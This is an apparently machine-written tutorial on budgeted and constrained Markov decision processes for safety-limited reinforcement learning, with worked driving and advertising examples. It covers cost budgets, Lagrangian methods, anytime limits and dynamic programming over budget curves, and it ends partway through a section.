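# Budgeted Markov decision processes: learning policies for adjustable safety limits

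## Background: maximising reward under a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Often the behaviour that scores best also does harm or uses up something scarce, and the people responsible want to limit the harm or the use. A budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP) is a mathematical model of such problems in which the limit is adjustable. A single trained program takes the limit as an input and scores as highly as it can within it. The model builds on two older ones, the Markov decision process and its constrained version. A small driving problem illustrates both.

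*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car on a two-lane road, with slow vehicles ahead of it and others approaching in the opposite lane. The car saves time by overtaking in the oncoming lane.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task like this as a sequence of steps. At each step the program observes a state, here the position and velocity of every vehicle on the road, and picks an action: change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. It then receives a reward, here proportional to the car's speed. The road moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The designer usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$,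 where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its weight.

The value function of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given state onward. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$. For a car stuck behind a lorry, each action is worth the speed it yields now plus the discounted value of the traffic situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of the state is the worth of the best action. Once the equation holds in every state, the best policy is simply to take the maximising action each time. That policy never has to flip a coin, and it is the best one from every starting state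 at once.

With speed as the only reward, it is also a reckless driver.

### Why a penalty for danger gives poor control

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car does something dangerous. The penalty has to be the right size, and designers have often got this badly wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked reward functions from published research on self-driving. For nine of them, they could compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

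They then worked out, for each reward function, the crash rate at which driving scores exactly as well as staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

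These designers could have picked bigger penalties, but Knox and colleagues note that a program that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by learning not to move at all. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. That only helps a designer who already knows the true weight, and designers usually start from a view about how much danger is acceptable.

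A weight doesn't express that view, because it only fixes an exchange rate between speed and danger. The amount of danger that results also depends on the traffic, the car and the rest of the environment. Carrara and colleagues point out that, for given weights, all combinations of speed and crashes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the car maker can't control where on that line the best policy falls.

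In practice, people search for a penalty weight by trial and error. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on neural-network training in general, gives an example in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Getting within one percentage point of that target by adjusting a penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas a method that works with the target directly can do it in one. A weight found by trial and error rarely works for another task. No weight can meet some targets, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple patrolling task that no fixed weighting of rewards can specify.

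Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability that seems to me the more important one for safety work, so it deserves spelling out.

Outsiders can check and contest a stated limit, and they can see when someone loosens it. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

A single reward still makes sense in some cases. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for softer preferences. Anyone who can accurately value harm in the same unit as benefit does not need a separate limit, and Knox and colleagues themselves propose money as the unit for driving rewards. The constrained approach suits people who find it easier to state a tolerable level of harm than to value harm in that way.

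### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Besides the reward $r$, each step carries a cost $c$, a number that measures harm, risk or resource use. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\beta .$$

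The number $\beta$ is the budget. In the driving problem, Carrara and colleagues set the cost to $1/H$ for every step in the oncoming lane, where $H$ is the length of the episode. Without discounting, the total cost is the share of time spent in the oncoming lane, so $\beta = 0.1$ allows at most a tenth of the time on average. This does not hold with discounting, and the driving test used $\gamma = 0.9$ and episodes of 15 seconds. If the car makes one decision a second, a whole episode in the oncoming lane has a discounted cost of only about 0.53, so any budget above that does not constrain the policy.

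The limit also applies to the average cost over many runs, so a single run may exceed it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common ways to write a safety constraint, of which this is one. Stricter versions limit the total cost of every run or the cost of every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the torque on a robot arm as a case for a per-step limit, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. An average can still account for rare disasters. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is essentially the probability of failure, apart from discounting.

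Under a limit on expected cost, the best policy may need to be random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has two policies. Staying in lane earns an expected reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0, and overtaking earns 16 at a cost of 0.4. The budget is 0.1. A car that must always do the same thing has to stay in lane and earn 10, because overtaking exceeds the budget. A car that overtakes on a random quarter of its trips has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected reward of 11.5. Each overtaking trip still has an expected cost of four times the budget, but the constraint allows this because it applies to the average over all trips.

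One constraint is enough to create this need to randomise, though Kushwaha and colleagues link it to problems with several. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), proves this with an example that has two states and one constraint. If the process starts in the left-hand state three times out of four, the best policy without randomness earns 0.25 and the best randomised one earns 0.5. The best probabilities depend on where the process is likely to start, so a constrained MDP, unlike an ordinary one, may have no single policy that is best from every state.

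The amount of randomness can be kept small. According to a theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a non-random one. With a single budget, such a policy chooses randomly in at most one state, between two actions. Even so, randomness can be hard to defend to a customer or an accident investigator, as noted in the blog post. But if randomness is ruled out, even deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. With randomness allowed, linear programming solves a finite CMDP in polynomial time when the transition probabilities are known.

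### The Lagrangian method

When those probabilities are unknown or the problem is large, a common approach is Lagrangian relaxation. It replaces the constraint with a penalised reward, $r-\lambda c$, which any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise, and then adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ according to the result:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\text{measured cost}-\beta)\big),$$

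with $\alpha$ as the step size. Take the invented car again, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 20$ and a starting value of $\lambda = 10$. Overtaking now scores $16-10\times0.4=12$ against 10 for staying in lane, so the car overtakes. Its cost of 0.4 is 0.3 over the limit, and $\lambda$ rises by 6 to 16. At that price overtaking scores only 9.6, so the car stays in lane, its cost falls 0.1 below the limit, and $\lambda$ drops by 2 to 14. Overtaking pays again, and $\lambda$ jumps to 20. From there it runs through 18 and 16 back to 14, and the cycle repeats. The multiplier acts as a price of cost, the reward given up per unit of cost avoided, and it hovers around the break-even price of $(16-10)/0.4=15$.

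The car in this example never settles on a policy that solves the problem. It overtakes in one round out of four, so its average cost is 0.1, but if the procedure is stopped at any point, the car will either always overtake or never overtake. Knowing the ideal multiplier in advance doesn't help either. At $\lambda = 15$ both policies score 10, as does every mixture of them, so an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may return any of these. The blog post identifies this as the flaw in the idea that the right multiplier turns a CMDP back into an ordinary MDP. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address it by continuing to update the multiplier after training, while the system operates. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

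### From one limit to all of them

The designer has to choose $\beta$ before training, which Carrara and colleagues call the major limitation of the CMDP. A manufacturer that trains a car for a budget of 0.1 and later wants 0.05 has to train again. It also has to choose the budget before seeing how much speed the car would gain from each increase in risk.

The BMDP removes that restriction by making the budget an input to the policy, so one solution covers every $\beta$ in a range. Boutilier and Lu introduced it in 2016 in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for online advertising, where the cost is money spent on each customer. Carrara and colleagues applied it to safety in 2019, with continuous states and unknown dynamics. In their simulation, a car with a budget of 1 moves straight into the oncoming lane and drives as fast as it can. With a budget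 of 0 it keeps to its lane at low speed, and with 0.2 it sometimes overtakes but promptly steers back.

People who speak of "learned constraint levels" in this setting could mean any of three things:

1. A policy learned for every level. This is the BMDP proper. A person still sets the limit, but can do so at run time. A recent example is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), where the training problem contains a separate constraint for each budget in a finite set: the probability of overspending that budget must stay below a common threshold.

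2. Budgets that the policy assigns to its own next states. In the version by Carrara and colleagues, the policy outputs an action together with the budget that will apply at the next step. Boutilier and Lu likewise divide what remains after an action among the states that might follow, giving more to those where spending achieves more. This is part of the machinery for solving a BMDP, and some budget-conditioned policies do without it. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which concerns learning safe behaviour from recorded data, an update rule computes the remaining budget after each step.

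3. A limit that an algorithm infers or adjusts. Here the number $\beta$ itself is the output, which is a separate problem from the BMDP. Boutilier and Lu come close to it when they split an advertiser's total among many customers: a greedy procedure keeps giving the next portion of money to the customer on whom it buys the most extra value. The algorithm sets each customer's budget, while the advertiser sets the total.

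The Lagrangian method fits none of these descriptions. During training it adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on cost, but $\beta$ stays at the value the designer chose.

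## Stating a safety problem as a budgeted MDP

A BMDP has almost the same ingredients as a constrained MDP. Boutilier and Lu write it as

$$\langle S, A, P, U, C, B_{\max}, \gamma\rangle,$$

which lists the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the benefit of being in each state, the cost of each action, the largest budget worth considering and the discount factor. The list contains no limit on cost, because the budget $b$ is an input to the policy and can take any value from 0 to $B_{\max}$.

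In their advertising problem, the reward is the benefit minus the cost, so a dollar spent on an advertisement both reduces the reward and counts against the budget. Carrara and colleagues instead count time in the oncoming lane only against the budget, without reducing the reward.

### The budget as part of the state

In Carrara and colleagues' version, the policy takes an augmented state $(s,\beta)$ as input and outputs an augmented action $(a,\beta_a)$, where $\beta_a$ is the budget for the next step. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with the usual probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the next augmented state is $(s',\beta_a)$.

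On its own, this would let a policy start with a budget of 0.1 and output 5 for the next step. The definition of an optimal policy closes that gap. Write $V_r^\pi(s,\beta)$ and $V_c^\pi(s,\beta)$ for the expected discounted reward and cost of policy $\pi$ from that point on. An optimal policy meets three conditions, in strict order of priority:

1. It respects the budget: $V_c^\pi(s,\beta)\le\beta$.
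2. No other policy that respects the budget earns more reward.
3. If several policies tie on reward, it has the lowest cost among them.

It has to meet them for every state and every feasible budget in the range.

Because the order is strict, no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the budget, but below the budget, cost only matters for breaking exact ties in reward. Suppose a car with a budget of 0.1 can earn 11.49 at a cost of 0.02 or 11.50 at a cost of 0.1. It takes the second option and uses five times as much of the oncoming lane for almost no gain. The tie-break only helps when the extra cost brings no extra reward, for example on an empty road where the car could drive equally fast in either lane. A designer who wants less harm even below the limit also has to put a penalty in the reward, as Boutilier and Lu do with money.

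*Beyond Hard Constraints* explains that subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs, instead of having the policy output a budget, enforces the limit when outcomes are deterministic but not when they are random. The paper gives the remaining budget after a step with cost $c$ as $(\beta-c)/\gamma$.

An invented example, without discounting, illustrates the problem. A car with a budget of 0.1 closes up behind a lorry. Three times in four nothing happens. One time in four the lorry brakes hard and the car has to swerve into the oncoming lane, at an expected cost of 0.4. The expected cost of closing up is therefore 0.1, which the budget allows. Subtraction leaves a budget of 0.1 either way, though, and after the swerve no policy can keep to it. Boutilier and Lu instead give each possible next state its own budget, here 0.4 after the swerve and 0 on the clear road. They require only that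 the average of these budgets, plus the cost just incurred, stays within the original one. (The next section explains how to compute the best split.)

Carrara and colleagues' version is less flexible here because the policy outputs $\beta_a$ before the next state is known, so the same budget has to apply to both outcomes. A budget of 0.1 is too small for the swerve. Raising it to 0.4 allows the swerve but also lets the car use 0.4 on overtaking when the road is clear, which brings the expected cost of the whole plan to 0.4.

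### What the designer has to choose

The most important choice is what to count as cost. In the driving problem, it is time in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues' other test is a spoken dialogue system that fills in a form, for example with the area, price range and type of food for a restaurant booking. The system can ask the user to say an answer, which the speech recogniser may get wrong, or to enter it on a numeric keypad, which prevents errors but may annoy the user into hanging up. Completing the form without errors earns a reward, and a hang-up incurs a cost. If that cost is 1, a budget of 0.1 allows about one conversation in ten to end in a hang-up, ignoring discounting. A manager can judge whether that rate is acceptable more easily than they can judge a limit on the share of time in the oncoming lane, which measures exposure to one kind of collision rather than the collisions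 themselves.

The next step is to set the range of budgets. Its upper end need not exceed the cost of the policy that earns the most reward with no limit, since a larger budget would change nothing. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the discounted total cannot exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives a cruder bound that requires no policy.

Some low budgets may be impossible to meet. Boutilier and Lu rule this out by assuming that every state offers an action with zero cost, so that even a budget of 0 has a policy. This assumption is reasonable in advertising, where the advertiser can always choose not to show an advertisement, but a car halfway through overtaking has no zero-cost action. In a 15-step episode, the current step in the oncoming lane already costs $1/15$, or about 0.067, so from there the car cannot meet a budget of 0.05 whatever it does next.

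Without a free action everywhere, a budget is feasible in state $s$ only if

$$\min_\pi V_c^\pi(s)\le\beta .$$

Carrara and colleagues restrict the problem to pairs of state and budget that pass this test. (Their formula has $\ge$, evidently by mistake, since they define respecting the budget with $\le$.) *Beyond Hard Constraints* applies the same test to single actions and rules out any action after which every policy would exceed the budget in expectation. A feasible state always has at least one action left.

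Finding the minimum achievable cost is an ordinary MDP with cost in place of reward, so a designer can solve it before choosing a reward function. Solving it early is useful because an operator who can enter any budget at run time will eventually enter one below the minimum. The system needs a rule for that case, such as refusing the request or using the policy with the lowest cost.

The last choice is whether to discount the cost. Carrara and colleagues discount cost and reward at the same rate. Boutilier and Lu discount rewards but not spending in their experiments, and Wachi and colleagues give the cost its own discount factor. Discounting can let a dangerous policy meet a safety budget. At $\gamma=0.9$, a crash with a cost of 1 that happens 22 steps from now has a discounted cost of $0.9^{22}$, or just under 0.1, so a policy that always crashes at that point stays within a budget of 0.1.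 Leaving the cost undiscounted avoids this, but the episodes then have to end, or the total may grow without bound.

### Limits on the average and limits on each run

So far the limit has applied to expected cost. Other kinds of limit can lead to quite different behaviour. In the table, $C$ is the total cost of a run and $C_t$ is the cost up to step $t$.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le\beta$ |
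| Probability of exceeding | $\Pr(C>\beta)\le\delta$ |
| Anytime | $C_t\le\beta$ at every step of every run |
| Expected future cost | from every point a run can reach, the expected cost still to come is below a threshold |

Limiting the average cost makes sense when a low cost in one run can make up for a high cost in another. Boutilier and Lu simulated 1,000 customers with an expected budget of 10 each. The average spend was 10.012, but 32.7% of customers cost more than 10, and 28.7% exceeded that budget by at least half. This is fine for an advertiser. Across four total budgets, the policy earned two to three times as much as a rule that held each customer to their own budget.

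That comparison probably overstates how much a strict budget lowers earnings. The strict rule applied the policy designed for expected budgets to the money each customer had left, and a policy designed for strict budgets would presumably do better. In a larger model built from a real advertiser's data, the difference almost vanished. At the tighter of two budgets, the expected-budget policy earned 113,358 and the strict rule earned 112,879.

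When the cost is injury, pooling is much harder to defend, because a safe trip does not help someone injured on a dangerous one. If costs are never negative, a limit on the average does imply a limit on bad runs, but one too weak for most people to accept as a safety guarantee: at most half of the runs can cost twice the budget or more.

A limit on probability addresses bad runs directly, but it needs a second number, the tolerated chance $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues describe how to obtain such a limit from a limit on expected cost when the aim is to stay out of unsafe states. The designer sets a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, without discounting. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so an expected budget of 0.01 keeps that chance at or below 1%. This bound is conservative, since a run with ten unsafe steps uses ten times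 as much budget as a run with one. *Efficient algorithms for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with limited budget* (Moreira, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) instead fixes the budget and minimises the probability of exceeding it. A limit on probability does not account for how far a run exceeds the budget.

Under an anytime limit, the accumulated cost may never exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with fuel, since a car that meets a limit on expected fuel use can still run out on a particular trip. Their model treats refuelling as a negative cost, so they check the limit at every step. A check on the final total alone would miss a car that ran out of fuel halfway and was refilled later.

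*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the best action depends on the kind of limit. The budget is 0.5. The first action always has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. The second has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so the second action is better under a limit on expected cost. In the paper's own setting, the episode ends as soon as the cost exceeds the budget. The second action then earns no reward half the time, so its average reward falls to 0.4 and the first action is better.

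Ending the episode after a violation is still weaker than forbidding the violation. If the second action earned 1.2, its average would be 0.6 and the best policy would take it, exceeding the budget in half of all runs. McMahan and Zhu criticise this kind of setting because the program keeps what it earned before the violation, so it may gain from unsafe actions. An anytime limit would forbid the second action regardless of its reward.

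A policy can also meet a limit on average cost while some points within a run are dangerous. In the lorry example, the car that has just swerved faces an expected cost of 0.4, but the policy still meets the expected limit because the clear road costs nothing. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay below a threshold after every possible history, as if the process were starting afresh. A threshold of 0.1 would rule out the policy in the lorry example. One of their motivating cases is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. Its collision risk may be low on average over the whole deployment but unacceptable from that position.

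### Why the current state is not enough

A second example from Chen and colleagues concerns what information the policy needs. As before, the budget is 0.5 and the episode ends if the cost exceeds it. The first step has a cost of either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and always leads to the same state. (The paper prints 1 instead of 0.5, but a cost of 1 would exceed the budget immediately and leave no decision to make.) In that state, an action with no cost gives a reward of 0.5, and an action with a cost of 0.5 gives a reward of 1.

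The right choice depends on what the first step cost. With a budget of 0.5 left, the policy should take the expensive action, and with nothing left it should take the free one. It then earns 0.75 on average. A policy that depends only on the state cannot distinguish the two cases. If it always takes the free action, it earns 0.5. If it always takes the expensive one, it earns 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. Randomizing between the two actions also averages 0.5.

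If the limit in this example applies to expected cost instead, a policy that ignores the past can take the expensive action half the time. The first step costs 0.25 on average, so the policy's expected cost is exactly 0.5, and it earns 0.75. In general, a constrained MDP with one fixed, expected budget needs no memory. Under an expected limit, the augmented state therefore includes the budget only so that one policy can serve many budgets. When the limit applies to each run, the policy needs the budget in its state even if the starting budget is always the same, because it has to keep track of the cost so far.

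The limit on expected future cost also requires memory. In an example by Gan and Mandal, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a shared third state, where one action has both a reward and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 for the first starting state and 1 everywhere else. A policy based only on the current state can never take the action, because the run might have begun in the first state, so its reward is 0. A policy that also uses the starting state can take the action in the half of runs that begin in the second state.

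Sometimes the policy cannot observe the current state. In *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs*, Vora, Grussing and colleagues (2023) plan maintenance for building parts whose condition is unknown until someone inspects them. They found that Boutilier and Lu's way of tracking expected cost would sometimes exceed the budget in this setting. They instead add the total spent so far to the state, since that amount is always known.

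### How hard strict limits are to compute

Linear programming can efficiently find the best policy under an expected limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime limit is NP-hard, even with a single state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step, the policy either takes an item or leaves it. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. Any method that found the best policy would therefore also solve the knapsack problem.

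With two or more budgets, for example one for fuel and one for risk, it is NP-hard in general to find any policy that never breaks them, let alone a good one. (If every state has an action that costs nothing, this particular difficulty disappears, because always taking that action is feasible.)

McMahan and Zhu show that a policy that is optimal for the easier problem, which has an expected limit, can exceed an anytime limit by any amount. They also show that shrinking the budget in the easier problem until the violations stop can sacrifice almost all of the reward.

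The best achievable reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. Chen and colleagues describe a state with three actions. One costs exactly the remaining budget and earns 0.5, another costs slightly less and earns 0, and the third costs slightly more and earns 1. Even a tiny error in measuring the remaining budget changes the result to 0 or 1. Under an expected limit, a policy could smooth out such jumps by randomly mixing actions. Randomness doesn't help under an anytime limit, because there is always a non-random policy that does at least as well, and an accident investigator would probably prefer one.

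These results describe the worst case, which for a single budget arises only when costs are measured to many digits. If costs come in coarse units, McMahan and Zhu's method adds the cost so far to the state and solves the resulting ordinary MDP in polynomial time. If costs are finer, the method rounds them, so the total may exceed the budget by a small amount that the designer chooses. The rounded version also takes polynomial time if no single cost is enormous.

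The number of states can still become a problem. A single cost with 100 possible levels multiplies the number of states by 100, and three such costs multiply it by a million. Moreira and colleagues report that earlier algorithms scaled poorly for this reason when costs could take many values. Their own algorithm is faster because it discards states that cannot matter.

Gan and Mandal's limit is easier to handle, but only for policies with memory. Finding a nearly optimal policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, even if small violations are allowed. An algorithm can find a history-dependent policy as close to optimal as desired in polynomial time, again with small violations. Instead of storing the whole history, this policy carries forward the expected reward and expected cost it still has to achieve and updates them after each step, much as a BMDP policy carries forward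 its budget.

### When the cost measures the wrong thing

The driving cost is the same for every second in the oncoming lane, whether the lane is empty for a kilometre or a lorry is approaching. It does not include anything that happens in the car's own lane, so a car that runs into the vehicle ahead without changing lanes has a cost of zero.

A policy can keep to every budget even when the cost has a fault like this, so compliance figures won't reveal it. The harm itself, here collisions, has to be recorded separately from the cost and compared across budgets. If collisions barely fall as the budget shrinks, or the car still crashes at a budget of 0, the cost is missing something. Another warning sign is when two runs have the same cost but one was plainly far more dangerous.

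Changing the budget does not fix this. Optimality depends only on expected reward and expected cost, so two policies with the same values for both are interchangeable at every budget, even if one crashes ten times as often. A budget of 0 keeps the car out of the oncoming lane and so prevents head-on crashes there. But it bans safe overtaking as well as dangerous overtaking, and it may lead to more rear-end collisions because the car spends longer behind slow vehicles.

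The designer has to change the cost instead, for example by penalising small gaps to other vehicles in either lane. A budgeted policy covers many budgets but only one definition of cost, so the designer then has to solve or train again. Penalising only collisions would be more direct, but collisions are rare, so a learning algorithm would have few examples. If nobody can write a formula for the harm, the designer may be able to infer the cost from people's judgements or behaviour, which a later section discusses.

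## Computing the policy for every budget when the model is known

If a designer knows the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, a computer can work out the best policy for every budget without a learning algorithm. Boutilier and Lu do this with dynamic programming, which solves the problem with one step left, uses that solution to solve the problem with two steps left, and continues back to the start.

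Ordinary dynamic programming picks the best action in each state separately. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains why this fails under a resource limit. Spending the resource in one state leaves less for another, so the choices depend on each other, but the state contains no information about the resource.

Adding the budget to the state solves this problem, but the budget can be any number from 0 to $B_{\max}$, so a table with a row for every budget would need infinitely many rows. Boutilier and Lu's method works because only finitely many budgets matter when the number of steps is finite.

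### Useful budgets

It is easiest to begin with policies that never randomise. Let $V^t(i,b)$ be the best expected reward from state $i$ with $t$ steps left and a budget of $b$. With no steps left, the agent receives the benefit of the state it is in, whatever its budget. Before that,

$$V^t(i,b)=\max_{a,\;b_j\ge 0}\Big[r(i,a)+\gamma\sum_j P(j\mid i,a)\,V^{t-1}(j,b_j)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(i,a)+\sum_j P(j\mid i,a)\,b_j\le b .$$

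Besides an action, the agent chooses a budget $b_j$ for each possible next state $j$, as in the lorry example. (This is the undiscounted form of the constraint, which Boutilier and Lu use in their experiments.)

A budget is useful if every smaller budget yields less reward. Between one useful budget and the next, extra budget does not increase the reward, so a graph of reward against budget looks like a staircase. The computer only has to store the point where each step begins.

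To find the steps for one action, the algorithm lists every way of assigning each possible next state one of that state's useful budgets. It computes the expected cost and value of each combination, and discards any whose cost is at least as high as another's and whose value is no higher. It then pools the remaining combinations for all the actions and applies the same rule again.

In an invented example without discounting, an agent can follow the main road from the start, which uses none of the budget and leads to state $j$ or state $j'$ with probability 0.5 each. The algorithm has already found the useful budgets for both states. At $j$, budgets of 0, 1 and 2 yield rewards of 0, 4 and 5. At $j'$, budgets of 0 and 2 yield rewards of 0 and 6. There are therefore six ways to combine a budget at $j$ with a budget at $j'$.

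| Budget at $j$ | Budget at $j'$ | Expected cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |

Two combinations require a budget of 1, and the algorithm drops the one that earns 2.5. If the agent can also take a shortcut that earns 4.2 on the same budget, the shortcut replaces the other combination. The finished staircase then starts at 0 and rises to 2 at a budget of 0.5, 4.2 at 1, 5 at 1.5 and 5.5 at 2.

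### From a staircase to a concave curve

On this staircase, an agent with a budget of 1.2 earns 4.2, the same as with a budget of 1. Randomising lets it use the remaining 0.2. It takes the short cut with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows the main road with a budget of 1.5. Its expected cost is $0.6\times1+0.4\times1.5=1.2$, and its expected value is $0.6\times4.2+0.4\times5=4.52$.

An agent can use the same trick to reach any point on a straight line between two steps. The best attainable curve is therefore the upper edge of the points' convex hull, shaped like a string pulled tight over the top of them. The points for some useful budgets lie below this edge. One is (0.5, 2), because an agent that takes the short cut half the time, and otherwise follows the main road with a budget of 0, also has an expected cost of 0.5 but earns 2.1.

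Randomising also makes the calculation easier, because the algorithm no longer has to list combinations. Each next state now has a curve made of straight segments. The slope of a segment is the value gained per unit of budget, or "bang per buck" in Boutilier and Lu's terms. For each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It starts from the action's own cost, and the value the action has if every next state gets a budget of 0.
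2. It multiplies the length and height of each next state's segments by the probability of reaching that state. This leaves the slopes unchanged.
3. It joins all these segments end to end, steepest first.

It then pools the corners of the resulting curves for all actions and keeps the ones on the upper hull.

On the main road, $j$ contributes segments with slopes 4 and 1, and $j'$ contributes one with slope 3. After halving, the steepest segment adds 0.5 to the budget and 2 to the value, the segment from $j'$ adds 1 and 3, and the last segment from $j$ adds 0.5 and 0.5. The corners are (0, 0), (0.5, 2), (1.5, 5) and (2, 5.5). Adding the short cut at (1, 4.2) removes (0.5, 2), so the final curve has corners at (0, 0), (1, 4.2), (1.5, 5) and (2, 5.5).

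Boutilier and Lu show in their Theorem 3 that this greedy merge gives the highest expected value the action can achieve at each budget, given the curves at the next states. The merge works because each state's segments get flatter from left to right, so the algorithm never has to take a flatter segment to reach a steeper one after it.

Without randomising, the agent must give $j'$ either the full 2 or nothing, so allocating the budget becomes a packing problem. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) points out that the non-random problem includes many packing problems that generalise the knapsack problem.

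Theorem 4 states that for any state and any finite number of steps, the best value is piecewise linear, concave and never decreasing in the budget. It can't decrease because a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does. It is concave because the agent can always mix two budgets and get the average of their values.

With infinitely many steps, the curve is still concave and never decreases (Theorem 5), but it may have infinitely many corners, so a computer has to stop after a finite number of iterations. If the remaining error in the Bellman equation is at most $\epsilon$, the values are within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. At $\gamma=0.975$, the discount factor in Boutilier and Lu's experiments, this bound is $40\epsilon$.

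### Too many corners

Even with a finite number of steps, the curve can have a huge number of corners. If there are $|A|$ actions and each leads to at most $d$ next states, the curve with $t$ steps left has $O((|A|d)^t)$ corners. The merge combines the segments from up to $d$ states, and the algorithm pools the results for $|A|$ actions, so each further step can multiply the number of corners by $|A|d$. With five actions and three next states each, the number can grow by a factor of up to 15 per step, or about 760,000 over five steps.

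(Boutilier and Lu state the same bound for the staircase. But there the algorithm combines every level at one next state with every level at the others, so the numbers multiply instead of adding up, and the staircase can grow even faster.)

This growth comes from computing the whole curve. For any single budget, linear programming still finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time. A designer who needs only a dozen budgets from one starting state could solve a dozen linear programs and randomise between neighbouring solutions. Dynamic programming is more useful when the agent may start in many states, because it produces a curve for each.

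Boutilier and Lu limit the number of corners in each curve by pruning those where the slope changes little. Their algorithm builds each hull from left to right and deletes the latest corner if the slopes before and after it differ by no more than a set tolerance. In the example, the final curve has slopes of 4.2, 1.6 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.7, the algorithm would delete the corner at (1.5, 5), and the value at a budget of 1.5 would fall from 5 to 4.85. The error from one deletion is at most the tolerance times the length of the segment before the corner, here $0.7\times0.5=0.35$. The algorithm can also delete corners that are very close together.

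Errors from pruning can build up over many steps, but they only affect the reward. Each remaining corner gives the exact expected cost and value of a real policy, so a pruned solution stays within the expected budget.

Gan and Mandal approximate in the opposite direction. For each state, their method computes the set of all achievable pairs of reward and cost, rather than just its upper edge. It starts with a box large enough to hold every achievable pair and repeatedly removes pairs that no choice of action and later pairs could produce. These sets can also become exponentially complicated, so the method rounds them outward to the points of a grid.

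The designer can choose the maximum error in advance, which Boutilier and Lu's pruning thresholds don't directly allow, but the policy may exceed its cost limits by a small chosen amount. The grid also has to be very fine. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the permitted errors are 0.1, each state needs about 16 million grid points. Gan and Mandal's implementation therefore searches for the corners directly instead of checking every point.

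### What pruning saves

Boutilier and Lu tested their algorithm on models of customers responding to advertisements. The smallest model has 15 states, which follow a customer from indifference through several searches to a purchase from the advertiser or a competitor. Its five actions are levels of advertising. A more intense campaign costs more but makes the customer more likely to move towards a purchase.

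They built two larger models from a real advertiser's records of 3.6 million sequences of contacts with customers. All the calculations used a horizon of 50 steps. The table gives the average number of segments in each state's curve and the true value at the point where the largest error occurred.

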